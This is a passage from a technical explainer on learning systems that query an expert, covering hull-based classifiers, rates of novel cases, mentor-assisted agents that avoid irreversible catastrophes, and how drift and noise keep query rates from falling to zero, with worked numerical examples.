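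Réveillard and colleagues add up these shares over the stream and find that the expected regret, and so the number of queries, grows no faster than a constant times log^d T. The constant is higher for regions with more corners, edges and faces. The result holds for any distribution that covers the whole space without concentrating too heavily anywhere. If the embeddings all have length 1, as they do for many text models, the exponent is d − 1 instead of d.

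Réveillard and colleagues also show that, in one dimension, no algorithm can improve on logarithmic growth. After t evenly spread cases, the gap between the nearest cases on either side of a border is still about 1/t wide, even if the system has asked about every case. A new case in that gap could belong to either side, so the system has to ask or risk a mistake. Adding up 1/t over the stream gives a logarithm. But the proven minimum for five answers and 10,000 cases is less than half a query, against the upper bound of 92, so the theorem establishes how the total grows but gives little information about its size.

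A power of a logarithm eventually grows more slowly than T, so CHC's query rate tends to zero in any number of dimensions, but this can take a very long time. In d dimensions, a hull has no volume until it has at least d + 1 points, and it covers a negligible part of the space until the number of points is exponential in d. The value of e^d is about 22,000 for ten dimensions and about 5 × 10²¹ for 50, and text embeddings have far more than 50 dimensions.

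In the simulations, the number of queries rose steeply with the number of dimensions. With 5,000 evenly spread cases and five possible answers, CHC made 59 queries in one dimension, 1,476 in four and 4,725 in ten, not counting those made before every answer had appeared once. In 50 dimensions it queried every case. A company that ran CHC on text embeddings would see a query rate close to 100% for the whole life of the product, even though the theorem that the rate tends to zero is valid.

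### Using clusters to ask less

Real questions tend to cluster around typical wordings, but CHC makes little use of this. On 5,000 clustered cases in ten dimensions, it still queried the expert 4,400 times. Réveillard and colleagues therefore propose two bolder methods.

The Center-based Classifier asks about every case until it has seen enough examples of each answer, then averages each answer's examples to estimate the centre of its cluster. After that, it gives the answer with the nearest centre and never asks again. If there are N equally common answers, the clusters are far enough apart and T is no more than e^d, its regret is at most proportional to N log N. The log N factor comes from waiting for the last few answers to appear.

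Its query rate is 100% until the switch and zero afterwards. The drop is part of the design and would happen even if the estimated centres were poor.

The Generalized Hull-based Classifier (GHC) uses an adjustable threshold τ, between 0 and 1, to decide when to ask the expert. It answers a new question on its own if the nearest hull is at most τ times as far away as the second nearest. If those distances are 0.2 and 0.5, their ratio is 0.4, so GHC answers when τ is 0.4 or more. At τ = 0 it is the same as CHC, and at τ = 1 it never asks once every possible answer has appeared at least once.

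On the clustered cases in ten dimensions, setting τ to 0.4 cut queries from 4,400 to 132 with no errors. On evenly spread cases, raising τ from 0.8 to 0.95 cut queries by much less, from 1,517 to 528, while errors rose from 196 to 816 and total regret almost doubled.

Réveillard and colleagues have no theorem on GHC's query rate, because the proof fails under one-sided feedback. CHC builds the same hulls it would have built by asking about every case. But GHC also answers cases outside its hulls, and since nobody tells it whether those guesses were right, it can't use them to extend the hulls. Its stored points are then no longer a fair sample of the stream.

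The experiment tested the methods on 7,365 real questions from Quora, sorted into 1,103 groups so that one answer would do for every question in a group. The system started with one example from each group and then received the remaining 6,262 questions one at a time. With the scores given earlier (+1, −1 and −10), each query puts the system 2 points behind one that knows every answer, and each error puts it 11 points behind.

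| Method, with embeddings from the model Mistral E5 | Regret after 6,262 questions |
|---|---|
| Always asking | 12,524 |
| GHC, τ = 0.1 | 7,898 |
| GHC, τ = 0.8 | 1,476 |
| GHC, τ = 0.9 | 836 |
| GHC, τ = 0.95 | 1,204 |
| Never asking, nearest example | 3,289 |

A regret of 836 means at most 418 queries, or 7% of the questions, and at most 76 errors. This is a good result with 4,096-dimensional embeddings, on which CHC would have failed. The Center-based Classifier did badly because it needed at least one more example from every group before it could stop querying the expert. Depending on its settings, it queried the expert on either none or all of the 6,262 questions.

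Two features of the test make GHC look better than it would at a new support desk. First, the best threshold was known only after comparing results on the same questions, and it varied by data set. It was 0.9 on Quora, and 0.8 and 0.3 on two others. A desk that chose 0.8 instead of 0.9 on the Quora questions would have had 77% more regret. Second, the system was given an example from each of the 1,103 groups, so it never had to handle a kind of question it hadn't seen before.

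### When an opponent chooses the cases

All the falling request rates so far depend on most new cases resembling earlier ones by chance. The opponent who picks cases near the border can keep the rates from falling, and Réveillard and colleagues show how.

Suppose there are two prices, and the border between them is equally likely to be at any weight from 0 to 10 kg. The opponent first presents a 5 kg parcel. If the border is below 5 kg, the next parcel weighs 2.5 kg, and otherwise it weighs 7.5 kg. Each parcel's weight is the midpoint of the range where the border could still be, so even a system that has asked the staff about every earlier parcel has no better than a 50% chance of guessing the next price.

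After 20 questions, the remaining interval is about a millionth of its original width. On a stationary stream with evenly spread weights, about one parcel in a million would land there, but here the opponent puts every parcel there. Under the Quora test's scoring, asking earns 2 points less than perfect knowledge, and guessing earns 5.5 less on average. The system therefore does best by asking every time, and its total regret grows in proportion to the number of cases. The opponent doesn't need to watch the system, since the sequence of questions depends only on where the border is.

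This opponent needs cases arbitrarily close to the border. If no parcel weighed within 10 grams of the border, the halving would stop after about nine questions. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) proves a more general result for cases that an opponent chooses. Its bounds on queries depend on how complicated the set of candidate models is and on how many cases have only a small margin in the expert's predictions, so an opponent who sends few such borderline cases cannot keep the system asking forever.

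Few support desks face a deliberate opponent, but customers may have some of the same effect if they answer easy questions themselves from the website and write in only about the borderline ones.

### Rare kinds of case

Even on a stationary stream with clear borders, a system can keep encountering new kinds of case. The Quora test left out these first encounters by providing an example from every group. Another of the data sets Réveillard and colleagues used has 99,785 questions from technical forums, which fall into 74,519 groups. A system that started with no examples and had to ask about the first question in each group would ask for help on about 75% of the questions. Even with an example provided from every group, the best version's average regret per question fell only from about a half after 3,000 questions to about a third after 24,000.

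The *Good–Turing estimate* predicts how often such new kinds will turn up. Alan Turing devised it during his wartime codebreaking work, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The estimated chance that the next case is of a new kind is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once so far, divided by the number of cases n. If the desk has received 10,000 questions and 600 kinds have come up only once, about 6% of the next questions will be of a new kind.

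The reason is the same as for the heaviest parcel. If we shuffle the 10,000 questions, the last one is of a new kind exactly when it is one of the 600 questions that are the only one of their kind. On an exchangeable stream, each question is equally likely to end up last, so the chance is 600/10,000. Strictly speaking, this is the chance that the 10,000th question was of a new kind, but the chance for the next question is almost the same.

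The estimate requires no assumption about how many kinds exist or how common they are, but it depends on how finely the desk sorts its questions. If "late return of a lamp" and "late return of a chair" count as separate kinds, more kinds will have appeared only once. It is useful to count two questions as the same kind when an answer to one would have settled the other.

How fast the rate of new kinds falls depends on the *tail* of the distribution, the many kinds that are each rare. In a common model, the frequency of the k-th most common kind is proportional to k^(−a), with a above 1 so that the frequencies of infinitely many kinds can add up to 100%. The closer a is to 1, the larger the share of cases that belong to rare kinds.

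After n cases, the kinds the desk is likely to have missed are mostly those with a frequency below about 1/n. Since the k-th kind has a frequency proportional to k^(−a), these are the kinds ranked below roughly n^(1/a). Kinds ranked below K have a combined frequency proportional to K^(1−a). Putting n^(1/a) in place of K gives a rate of new kinds proportional to

n^(1/a − 1)

Suppose 20% of questions are of a new kind after the first 1,000. The table shows what happens after 100,000 questions, for four values of a.

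| a | The rate of new kinds falls by a factor of | New kinds as a share of questions | The total number of kinds seen grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2% | 10 |
| 1.5 | 4.6 | 4.3% | 22 |
| 1.25 | 2.5 | 8% | 40 |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | 13% | 66 |

When a = 2, a hundredfold increase in questions makes new kinds ten times rarer. When a = 1.25, the same increase makes them about 2.5 times rarer, and the desk would need 100,000 times as many questions to make them ten times rarer. The parcel software, which had only five bands to learn, would need ten times as many for the same reduction.

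If the desk has to ask once about every new kind, these figures set a minimum for its query rate at each point, regardless of how well it handles the kinds it has already seen. Such a desk's queries grow sublinearly, because the rate tends to zero for any a above 1. But the decline could be almost too small to notice in a log covering a few years.

Two things could make requests fall faster. If the number of kinds of case is finite, the desk will eventually have seen nearly all of them, and new ones will then become rarer much more quickly than the formula predicts. A language model may also be able to answer some new kinds correctly from the company's documents without having seen an example, though its wrong guesses would be silent errors.

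## Guarantees for agents whose mistakes cannot be undone

The theorems about parcels and return limits treat each error as a fixed loss. A system can make 1,000 errors in its first million cases and still count as a success, because the average loss per case is low and keeps falling. This measure fails if a single error cannot be undone. Suppose the support desk belongs to a cloud storage company, and the software is allowed to delete files when a customer asks. If it wrongly deletes the only copy of a hospital's records, answering the next million questions correctly won't restore them.

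*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example of why no system can learn to avoid irreversible mistakes by trial alone. In one world, action *a* earns a point every time, and action *b* leads to a *trap*, Kosoy's term for a state with no way back, where the system earns nothing forever. In a second world, the two actions are swapped. The system can't tell the worlds apart until it has acted, so any learning method fails badly in at least one of them.

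Most of the theory avoids the problem of traps, which are states a system cannot recover from. Some theorems apply only if every error is recoverable, and others only if the system returns to its starting point after each attempt. A third approach evaluates the system only on how it acts from its current state, so a system stuck in a trap counts as optimal because no system could do better from there.

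Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour, by this last standard, in every environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never rule out that some neglected course of action would pay off, so it has to keep trying everything. Unless it can earn nearly the maximum reward forever, it will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or become permanently unable to destroy itself, which for a capable agent is a serious loss of ability.

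A system can avoid irreversible mistakes by asking an expert, because it can see which action the expert takes without trying the others. The hull-based classifier avoids every error this way, but only if the inputs that share an answer form a convex region. The guarantees below rest on other assumptions, and they differ enormously in how often the system must ask for help.

### Scoring an agent by its chance of survival

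Plaut and colleagues, who made sublinear queries a formal requirement, built a model for errors that cannot be undone. At each step the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the expert, whom they call a *mentor*. The payoff of an action is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is the chance of getting through the whole run without catastrophe.

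A small risk at each step lowers the product of the success probabilities much more than it lowers their average. An agent with a 99.9% chance of getting through each step has an excellent average payoff, but only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

Regret here is the mentor's chance of getting through the run minus the agent's. If those chances are 99% and 96%, the regret is 3 percentage points. Plaut and colleagues require the *total* regret to tend to zero as the planned length of the run, T, increases. (In the version they presented in 2025, Plaut and colleagues compare the logarithms of the two products, so that a fall from 2% to 1% counts as much as a fall from 100% to 50%.)

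The mentor follows a fixed policy, always taking the same action for the same input. The policy doesn't have to be the best one, but the guarantee is only that the agent will match the mentor, so it has no value if the mentor is bound to cause a catastrophe.

The agent never sees the payoffs, since in reality one finds out whether a disaster happened and not how likely it was. All its information comes from the mentor's answers, so it needs some reason to think that an answer to one case applies to another. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption *local generalization*. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, and μ(x, y) is the payoff of action y there, then for any two inputs x and x′

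|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′)

where L is a constant. In other words, borrowing the mentor's action from a nearby case costs little safety. If L is 0.1 and the nearest answered case is 0.02 away, the borrowed action adds at most 0.2 percentage points of risk.

Whether this holds depends on how the system represents its cases. It does not hold if the question about the custom-made lamp lies right beside one about an ordinary lamp and the wrong reply is costly. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives a medical example. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a suitable representation would have to place the two spots far apart.

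The agent doesn't need to know L or the representation, only the distance to the nearest relevant case. But something like local generalization is necessary. If any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, the agent would have to avoid all errors, which Plaut and colleagues prove is impossible even for fairly simple sets of policies.

### A problem that requires constant supervision

Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any algorithm with sublinear queries, the worst-case regret tends to 1, the highest possible value. On some problems, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe although the mentor is perfectly safe. This is true even if the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

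The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe. The other is safe at the edges, but its risk rises steadily towards the middle, as steeply as L allows. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the completely safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. An answer in one section therefore gives no information about any other.

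With a million cases, 1,000 queries, 10,000 sections and L = 1, at least 9,000 sections never receive a query, and about 900,000 cases fall in them. The agent can only guess there, so it is wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the chance of surviving all of them is roughly 1 in 80,000.

The construction works when there are many more sections than queries but many fewer sections than cases. With a million sections instead of 10,000, the risk in each could rise so little that an agent that was wrong every time would still survive with a probability of at least 61%. If the number of queries grows sublinearly in T, a suitable number of sections always exists once T is large enough.

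### Random queries to learn and novelty queries to stay safe

The construction relies on a mentor whose policy can switch back and forth any number of times. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by limiting how complicated the policy can be. They assume the policy belongs to a class the agent knows, and they measure the complexity of that class in one of two ways.

The *VC dimension* is the largest number of inputs on which the class contains every possible combination of actions. It is 1 for a return limit, because no limit refuses the newer of two purchases and accepts the older. The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of errors an opponent can force on the best possible learner, even if the learner sees the right answer after every case. It is infinite for a border between two parcel prices, because the opponent can keep halving the range in which the border could lie.

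If the Littlestone dimension is finite, the inputs can arrive in any order. If only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must be *smooth*, meaning their distribution can change between steps but never concentrate too much on a small region. With a smoothness of 0.1, for example, a region that makes up 1% of the space can receive at most 10% of the probability at any step.

The algorithm uses Hedge, a standard method that keeps a weight for each candidate policy. If the class is infinite, a finite list that approximates it takes its place. The designers choose a small number ε, and n is the number of dimensions in which distances are measured. For each input, the agent does the following:

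1. With probability p = 1/√(εT), it asks the mentor whatever the input is. Hedge then lowers the weight of every policy that would have chosen a different action.
2. If it doesn't ask, Hedge draws one policy at random, in proportion to the weights, and looks up that policy's action.
3. The agent finds the nearest stored case in which the mentor chose *this same action*. If the distance is at most ε^(1/n), the agent takes the action.
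4. If the distance is greater, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores the case.

This rule counts only similar cases in which the mentor took the proposed action, whereas an ordinary novelty rule counts all similar cases. If the drawn policy favours deleting some files and the mentor has never deleted anything in a similar case, the agent asks for help, even if the request closely resembles ten that the mentor refused.

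The random queries keep the number of wrong actions low, and the novelty queries keep the added risk of each wrong action below L · ε^(1/n). With one dimension and a million cases, the recommended ε is 1/10,000, so p is 10%. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent then takes about 100 wrong actions. If L is 1, each adds a risk of at most 0.01%, for a total of about 1%.

### How slowly the bound on queries falls

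With the recommended ε, Plaut and colleagues show that the expected number of queries grows no faster than

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

apart from constants, a logarithm and a factor for how widely the inputs are spread. The exponent is below 1, so queries are sublinear for any n, but it gets close to 1 very quickly. The table gives the two kinds of query as shares of a million cases, with all other factors set to 1.

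| Dimensions, n | Random queries | Novelty queries | Added risk of catastrophe over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% | 6% |
| 5 | 53% | 28% | 28% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% | 52% |

With ten dimensions, the agent may ask about nearly three-quarters of cases and still have a 50% chance of a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. These are upper bounds, so an actual system could do much better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

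The random queries set the growth rate of the whole bound, T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), because they grow as √(T/ε), while the novelty queries grow only as 1/ε, or T^(4n/(4n+2)). In one dimension, if no two inputs are more than a distance of 1 apart, the random queries are ten times as numerous after a million cases. If the largest distance is 2 and there are ten dimensions, the bound on novelty queries is 1,024 times higher than at a distance of 1, and the random queries would overtake it only after more than 10^126 cases.

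The distinction matters for anyone reading a log, because the probability of a random query, p, is set by the planned length and stays constant throughout a run. In a one-dimensional run planned for a million cases, the novelty queries would die out and the query rate would settle at about 10%. The falling rate in the theorem describes how longer runs compare with shorter ones. Halving p takes a run 64 times as long in one dimension, and about 4 trillion times as long in ten. If the planned length is unknown, the designers can restart the algorithm with a doubled length each time it runs out. The random queries then become rarer in steps, but because of the schedule rather than learning.

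### When an action changes what happens next

The catastrophe model scores the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, but in practice an early action can lead the agent into situations that the mentor would never have faced. For example, a careless reply can turn a simple question into a dispute, and handling the dispute well doesn't undo the reply.

The paper on irreversible dynamics by Plaut and colleagues studies an agent whose actions affect which state comes next. The agent cannot get back from some states, and nobody resets it. It has to earn reward as well as avoid disaster. Regret is the difference between the mentor's total reward and the agent's when both start from the same state and each follows its own actions, so if the agent falls into a trap, its regret grows at every later step.

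The proof has three stages:

- The first takes any standard algorithm that sees the right action after every case and makes it learn from randomly chosen queries alone.
- The second adds the novelty check, which gives an agent that avoids catastrophe.
- The third shows that such an agent also earns high reward, without any change to the algorithm.

The last stage relies on the agent never seeing payoffs, which means its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The proof uses payoff functions that describe where actions lead. An agent with almost no total regret on all of them must visit each state with nearly the same probability as the mentor. Its total reward then falls short of the mentor's by at most T + 1 times its regret in the catastrophe model.

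The new proof also lowers the bound on queries to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), including for the catastrophe model. The number of wrong actions grows with 1/p rather than 1/p² as in the original proof, so the agent can use a smaller p, though random queries still make up most of the total. After a million steps, the bound on the query rate falls from 10% to about 3% in one dimension, and from 72% to 53% in ten.

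Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The bounds are barely sublinear when n is large, and listing enough candidate policies takes a lot of computation. The agent also has to measure distances perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, and nobody has built one. They suggest giving the agent a set of recorded cases at the start so it wouldn't have to cover the whole space with queries.

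### Imitating an expert in any environment

Another line of work replaces distances with Bayesian inference, where the system keeps a probability for each possible model and updates it as evidence arrives. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an *imitator* that learns to act like a human demonstrator. The imitator only has to predict the demonstrator, so the paper assumes nothing about the environment. Cases can follow any pattern, can react to the imitator's actions and may never repeat.

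These guarantees depend on the strong assumption that the demonstrator's way of choosing actions belongs to a known countable class of models. One such class is the set of all programs that run in time proportional to the length of their input. A program in this class can depend on the whole history, so the demonstrator may change habits over time, as long as some model in the class describes the change.

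At each step, the imitator ranks the models by their current probability. It keeps each model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is very small. For each action, the imitator then takes the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives that action. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the difference is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator.

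Suppose two models remain for a customer's request. One gives "refund" a probability of 70% and "refuse" 30%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%. The lower probabilities for each answer are 60% and 30%, so the imitator refunds 60% of the time, refuses 30% of the time and asks the remaining 10%. If one model were certain of "refund" and the other of "refuse", both minimums would be zero and the imitator would always ask. For experts who never vary their answers, the rule is therefore the same as CAL's, which is to ask whenever the remaining models disagree.

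In their theorem on queries, Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over an endless run is finite, where θ is the probability of asking at each step. They describe this as convergence to zero "in mean cube". The probability of asking can therefore exceed 10%, or any other fixed level, only a finite number of times on average.

Because the sum of cubes is finite, a standard inequality implies that expected total queries over T steps grow no faster than T^(2/3), which is sublinear. This rate doesn't depend on dimension. The total number of queries can still be infinite. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the cubes would sum to about 2.6 over an endless run, but the imitator would make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and would never stop querying.

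The dependence appears in the constant instead. If w is the probability that the imitator gives the true model at the start, the bound on the sum of cubes is

A · (24/w + 12) / α³

where A is the number of possible actions. The true model stays among the top ones throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w, so α has to be much smaller than w, and the bound grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w. A block of queries at the start can help, because it usually raises the probability of the true model before the imitator begins to act.

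Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agency with three clients. The demonstrator describes a suitable restaurant by four yes-or-no features, whose values it picks at random with probabilities that differ by client. A client leaves when the recommendations clearly stop matching those probabilities. The class contained about half a million models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator queried the demonstrator an average of 487 times per run, and no client left.

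That is 1.5% of all steps, but no client wanted anything on five-eighths of them, so the query rate was about 4% of real requests. The theorem would not have predicted either figure, because with equal starting probabilities and the α of 10^−14 used in the runs, it limits the sum of cubes only to about 2 × 10^50. The sum can't exceed 32,768 in a run of this length.

The choice between the two approaches depends on which assumption is easier to satisfy. Plaut and colleagues avoided Bayesian inference because updating the probabilities of a rich class of models is usually far too slow, and the class has to contain the true model. Cohen and colleagues concede that the second requirement is a problem, since a computer model of a person will always be somewhat wrong. The travel agency had neither problem, because its demonstrator was by design one of the half-million models.

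### Bayesian agents that pursue rewards

An imitator aims only to act like its expert. Several related agents try to earn at least as much reward as the expert, so they also have to learn about the world.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that considers the most probable models of the world, enough to cover, say, 95% of its total belief, and plans for the worst of them. To decide whether to ask its mentor for help, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one of the mentor according to its beliefs, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn. It asks for help if this reward exceeds its own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely ever to be the first to cause an event of a given kind, even if the designers can't define the event.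 The probability of asking tends to zero, but the theorem gives no rate.

Kosoy does give a very low rate of requests, but for a much smaller problem with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. The advisor must be "sane", meaning that it never enters a trap and always has at least some fixed chance of taking the best action. The agent samples a hypothesis and follows the best plan under it. It hands the decision to the advisor if, under at least one hypothesis it has not ruled out, the advisor would never take the planned action. Over H steps, the number of requests grows as H^(1/4), which is about 32 for a million steps. This figure is multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, or about 30 for ten hypotheses and 30,000 for a thousand. Unlike the agents that only match a mentor, this one approaches the best possible reward even if its advisor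 is mediocre.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) combines a safety rule with random requests for help. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers a huge loss possible. Once it expects high rewards, it sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. When its expected reward drops below a threshold, a mentor takes over. A mentor also takes control at random moments for several steps in a row, so that the agent can learn from good strategies it would not have tried.

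The expected number of safety takeovers stays below a fixed limit however long the run is, while random takeovers last on the order of T^(2/3) log T steps in total. Here too, most of the bound comes from random requests on a schedule set in advance, but their rate falls during the run, unlike the p in Plaut and colleagues' algorithm. With a discount factor of 0.9, the mentor would be in control about 19% of the time around the millionth step and 3% around the billionth. No computer can run the agent exactly, because its beliefs cover every computable environment.

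### What each guarantee assumes

The last column gives the growth of expert requests without constants, which for some of these agents are enormous.

| Guarantee | Cases or environment | Expert | Model class | Expert requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, catastrophe model | Any order, or smooth if only the VC dimension is finite | Fixed policy with local generalization | Known class of policies with finite Littlestone or VC dimension, containing the mentor's | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), later lowered to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
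| Plaut and colleagues, irreversible dynamics | Next state depends on the current state and action by a fixed rule; smooth if only the VC dimension is finite | Fixed policy; local generalization also for where actions lead | As above | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Cohen and colleagues, imitator | No assumption | May vary at random and over time | Known countable class containing the demonstrator's policy | At most T^(2/3) |
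| Cohen and Hutter | Belongs to a countable class; rewards stay above a positive minimum | Trusted not to cause the disasters in question | Countable classes containing the true world and the mentor | Rate tends to zero at an unknown speed |
| Kosoy | Finitely many states | Never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action | Finite list containing the truth about world and advisor | H^(1/4) for a horizon of H steps |
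| Ebtekar and Cohen | Any computable environment with rewards from 0 to 1 | One or more mentors, trusted not to cause the disasters in question | All computable environments | T^(2/3) log T |

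## Drift, noise and changing experts: why the rate can level off above zero

Most of the falling query rates so far depend on clear, unchanging right answers and an expert who stays equally good. At a real support desk, return policies change, some questions have no clear answer, and the staff get tired or go home. Any of these can keep the query rate from falling below some positive level, called a *floor*, however long the system learns.

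### How long an old answer stays useful

*Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) studies what happens when the right answers change gradually. The paper assumes that the mix of cases stays fixed, but the rule that determines the right answers can change after every case. Each new rule can differ from the previous one on at most a share Δ of cases. One of the paper's examples is face recognition, because people's faces change over the years.

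Suppose the support desk handles ten kinds of goods, each with its own return limit, and the company keeps adjusting those limits. An answer from m cases ago was right at the time, but the rule may have changed up to m times since. If each change affects at most a fraction Δ of cases, the old and current rules may disagree on up to mΔ of cases. Discarding old answers can also cause errors, because a system that learns from only m answers is wrong on about d/m of cases, where d is the VC dimension (10 for ten separate limits).

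The table shows both errors for Δ = 0.00001, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Answers the system remembers, m | Error from outdated answers, mΔ | Error from having few answers, d/m | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 10% | 10.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |

The total error is lowest when the two errors are equal. Setting mΔ = d/m gives a memory of √(d/Δ) answers and makes each error √(dΔ). For the ten limits, the memory is 1,000 answers and each error is about 1%. After the first 1,000 cases, more experience doesn't improve accuracy, because old answers expire as fast as new ones arrive.

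A company rarely knows Δ, so Hanneke and colleagues also give a method that works without it. The system learns from the longest recent stretch of the record that a single rule fits with only a few mistakes.

No method can guarantee an error much below √(dΔ). Helmbold and Long proved in 1994 that, for rules like these ten limits, no system can guarantee an error below √(dΔ)/e², even if it sees every right answer. With the numbers above, this lower bound is about 0.14%.

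### Requests under steady drift

The system does not have to ask about all 1,000 cases in its memory. Hanneke and colleagues divide the stream into batches of roughly √(d/Δ) cases. Within each batch, the system runs a version of CAL that tolerates some errors, so that a few outdated answers do not eliminate a good rule. At the start of the next batch, it restores all the candidate rules.

For the ten limits, a batch of 1,000 cases contains about 100 cases of each kind of goods. If we ignore drift within the batch, the chance of a query after n cases of one kind is 2/(n + 1), as it was for the parcels. That adds up to about 9.4 queries per limit, or 94 per batch. The query rate falls from 100% to about 2% within each batch and then jumps back up, so the average stays at about 9%. Someone who looked at only one batch would see a steep decline and might expect it to continue.

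Their theorem gives an upper bound on these requests. Over the first T cases, the expected number is at most a constant times

θ · ε · log(d/Δ) · T, where ε = √(dΔ) · log(1/(dΔ))

and θ is the largest disagreement coefficient of any candidate rule at error level ε. Apart from logarithms, this is θ√(dΔ) requests per case. Drift that is a hundred times slower therefore cuts the bound on the query rate roughly tenfold, if θ stays the same. But the logarithms matter a great deal in practice. For the ten limits, they multiply the 1% by about 127, so the bound exceeds 100% and is no help in predicting the actual rate.

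The factor θ can be as high as √d when cases are spread evenly over a sphere and a flat surface through its centre separates the two answers. Hanneke and colleagues remove θ from the bound in this setting. Their system asks only about cases in a band around its current estimate of the surface, and it narrows the band in stages.

A rough count shows why the query rate must have a floor, which an upper bound cannot prove. If all the drift goes into one of the ten limits, that limit can move far enough in 1,000 cases to make 1% of all answers wrong. The desk does not know which limit is moving, so it has to check each one at least once every 1,000 cases to keep its error below 1%. That is 10 requests per 1,000 cases, so the query rate cannot stay below 1% unless the desk accepts more errors.

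In an earlier paper, *Selective Sampling with Drift*, Moroshko and Crammer (2014) address the same problem without batches. Their system gradually reduces the influence of old answers and asks at random with the probability b/(b + m) described earlier, where m is now the case's distance from the border. They prove a bound on mistakes that grows with the total movement of the best rule, but for requests they only show that the expected number equals the sum of these probabilities. If b is 1 and no case is ever more than 9 from the border, the probability of asking never drops below 10%, with or without drift.

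### Drift that fades or comes in jumps

The query rate can still tend to zero if the drift slows towards zero. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the share of errors tends to zero if the total permitted drift grows more slowly than the number of cases. They show that this condition is also necessary for points spread evenly around a circle and divided by a straight line through its centre. Both results assume the system sees every right answer, so they concern errors and not requests.

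Their theorem on requests covers only a fixed Δ, but one can apply it in stages. If the permitted drift halves each time the number of cases doubles, each stage lasts twice as long as the one before, and its query rate is lower by a factor of about √2. Total queries then grow roughly with √T, so the query rate tends to zero. This works only if θ stays bounded and the designers know how fast the drift is fading.

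A company that overhauls its return policy every January and receives the same number of questions each year never meets the condition. But sudden changes can require far fewer queries than gradual ones. One complete overhaul every 100,000 cases gives the same average drift as Δ = 0.00001. If the company tells the software when each overhaul happens, the software can relearn the ten limits with about 186 queries a year, a query rate of 0.19% instead of 9%. Otherwise, the software needs additional queries to check for an overhaul, or a drift detector that raises the query rate when it fires.

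### Noise on a stationary stream

A floor can also appear when nothing changes. Amin and colleagues, who introduced "dual purpose" labelling, prove this for systems that choose a model paired with a query rule. In their proof, ρ is the highest query rate any permitted rule may have. The best pair makes the fewest errors on the cases it keeps, and η is its error rate on those cases. At the support desk, ρ might be 10% and η 3%.

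Their lower bound applies to any system that ends up close to the best pair and is close to it in at least half the rounds. On some stationary streams, such a system must make a number of queries proportional to (η + ρ)T, so its query rate cannot tend to zero.

The ρ part comes from cases with random labels, which make up a share ρ of the stream used in the proof. No model can predict these labels, so the best query rule keeps sending all of these cases to the expert for as long as the system runs.

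The η part has a different cause, which is that the standard for "close" gets stricter as the stream gets longer. The system's error rate must be within about √(dη/T) of the best pair's. With d = 10 and η = 3%, the system may be 0.55 percentage points worse than the best pair after 10,000 cases, but only 0.055 points worse after a million. Detecting a difference one-tenth as large takes about 100 times as many answers, so the number of answers needed grows in proportion to the number of cases. A desk that needed only a fixed level of accuracy could eventually stop making these requests.

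The algorithm that Amin and colleagues propose, DPL-IWAL, comes close to this minimum. It keeps a list of pairs that might still be the best. It asks about a case if the query rule of the currently best pair requires it. If not, it may still ask at random, with a higher probability when the remaining pairs differ more in their estimated losses on that case. The number of queries is at most about

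(θη + ρ)T + θ√T

where θ is a version of the disagreement coefficient. With θ = 2 and the percentages above, and without constants and logarithms, this allows a query rate of 36% over the first 100 cases, 18% over 10,000 and 16.2% over a million. The rate halves early on and then barely changes.

When training ends, the designers keep only the final pair, whose query rule stays within ρ. In this example, the rate could then drop from about 16% to 10% only because the system no longer asks for help in order to learn.

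### Cases that are nearly a toss-up

Whether the rate of asking levels off above zero often depends on the share of nearly ambiguous cases. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* measures ambiguity by the *margin*, the probability of the most likely answer minus that of the second most likely. If the expert would say "refund" 55% of the time and "refuse" 45%, the margin is 10%. The system asks whenever its estimate of the margin is small compared with its uncertainty about that estimate.

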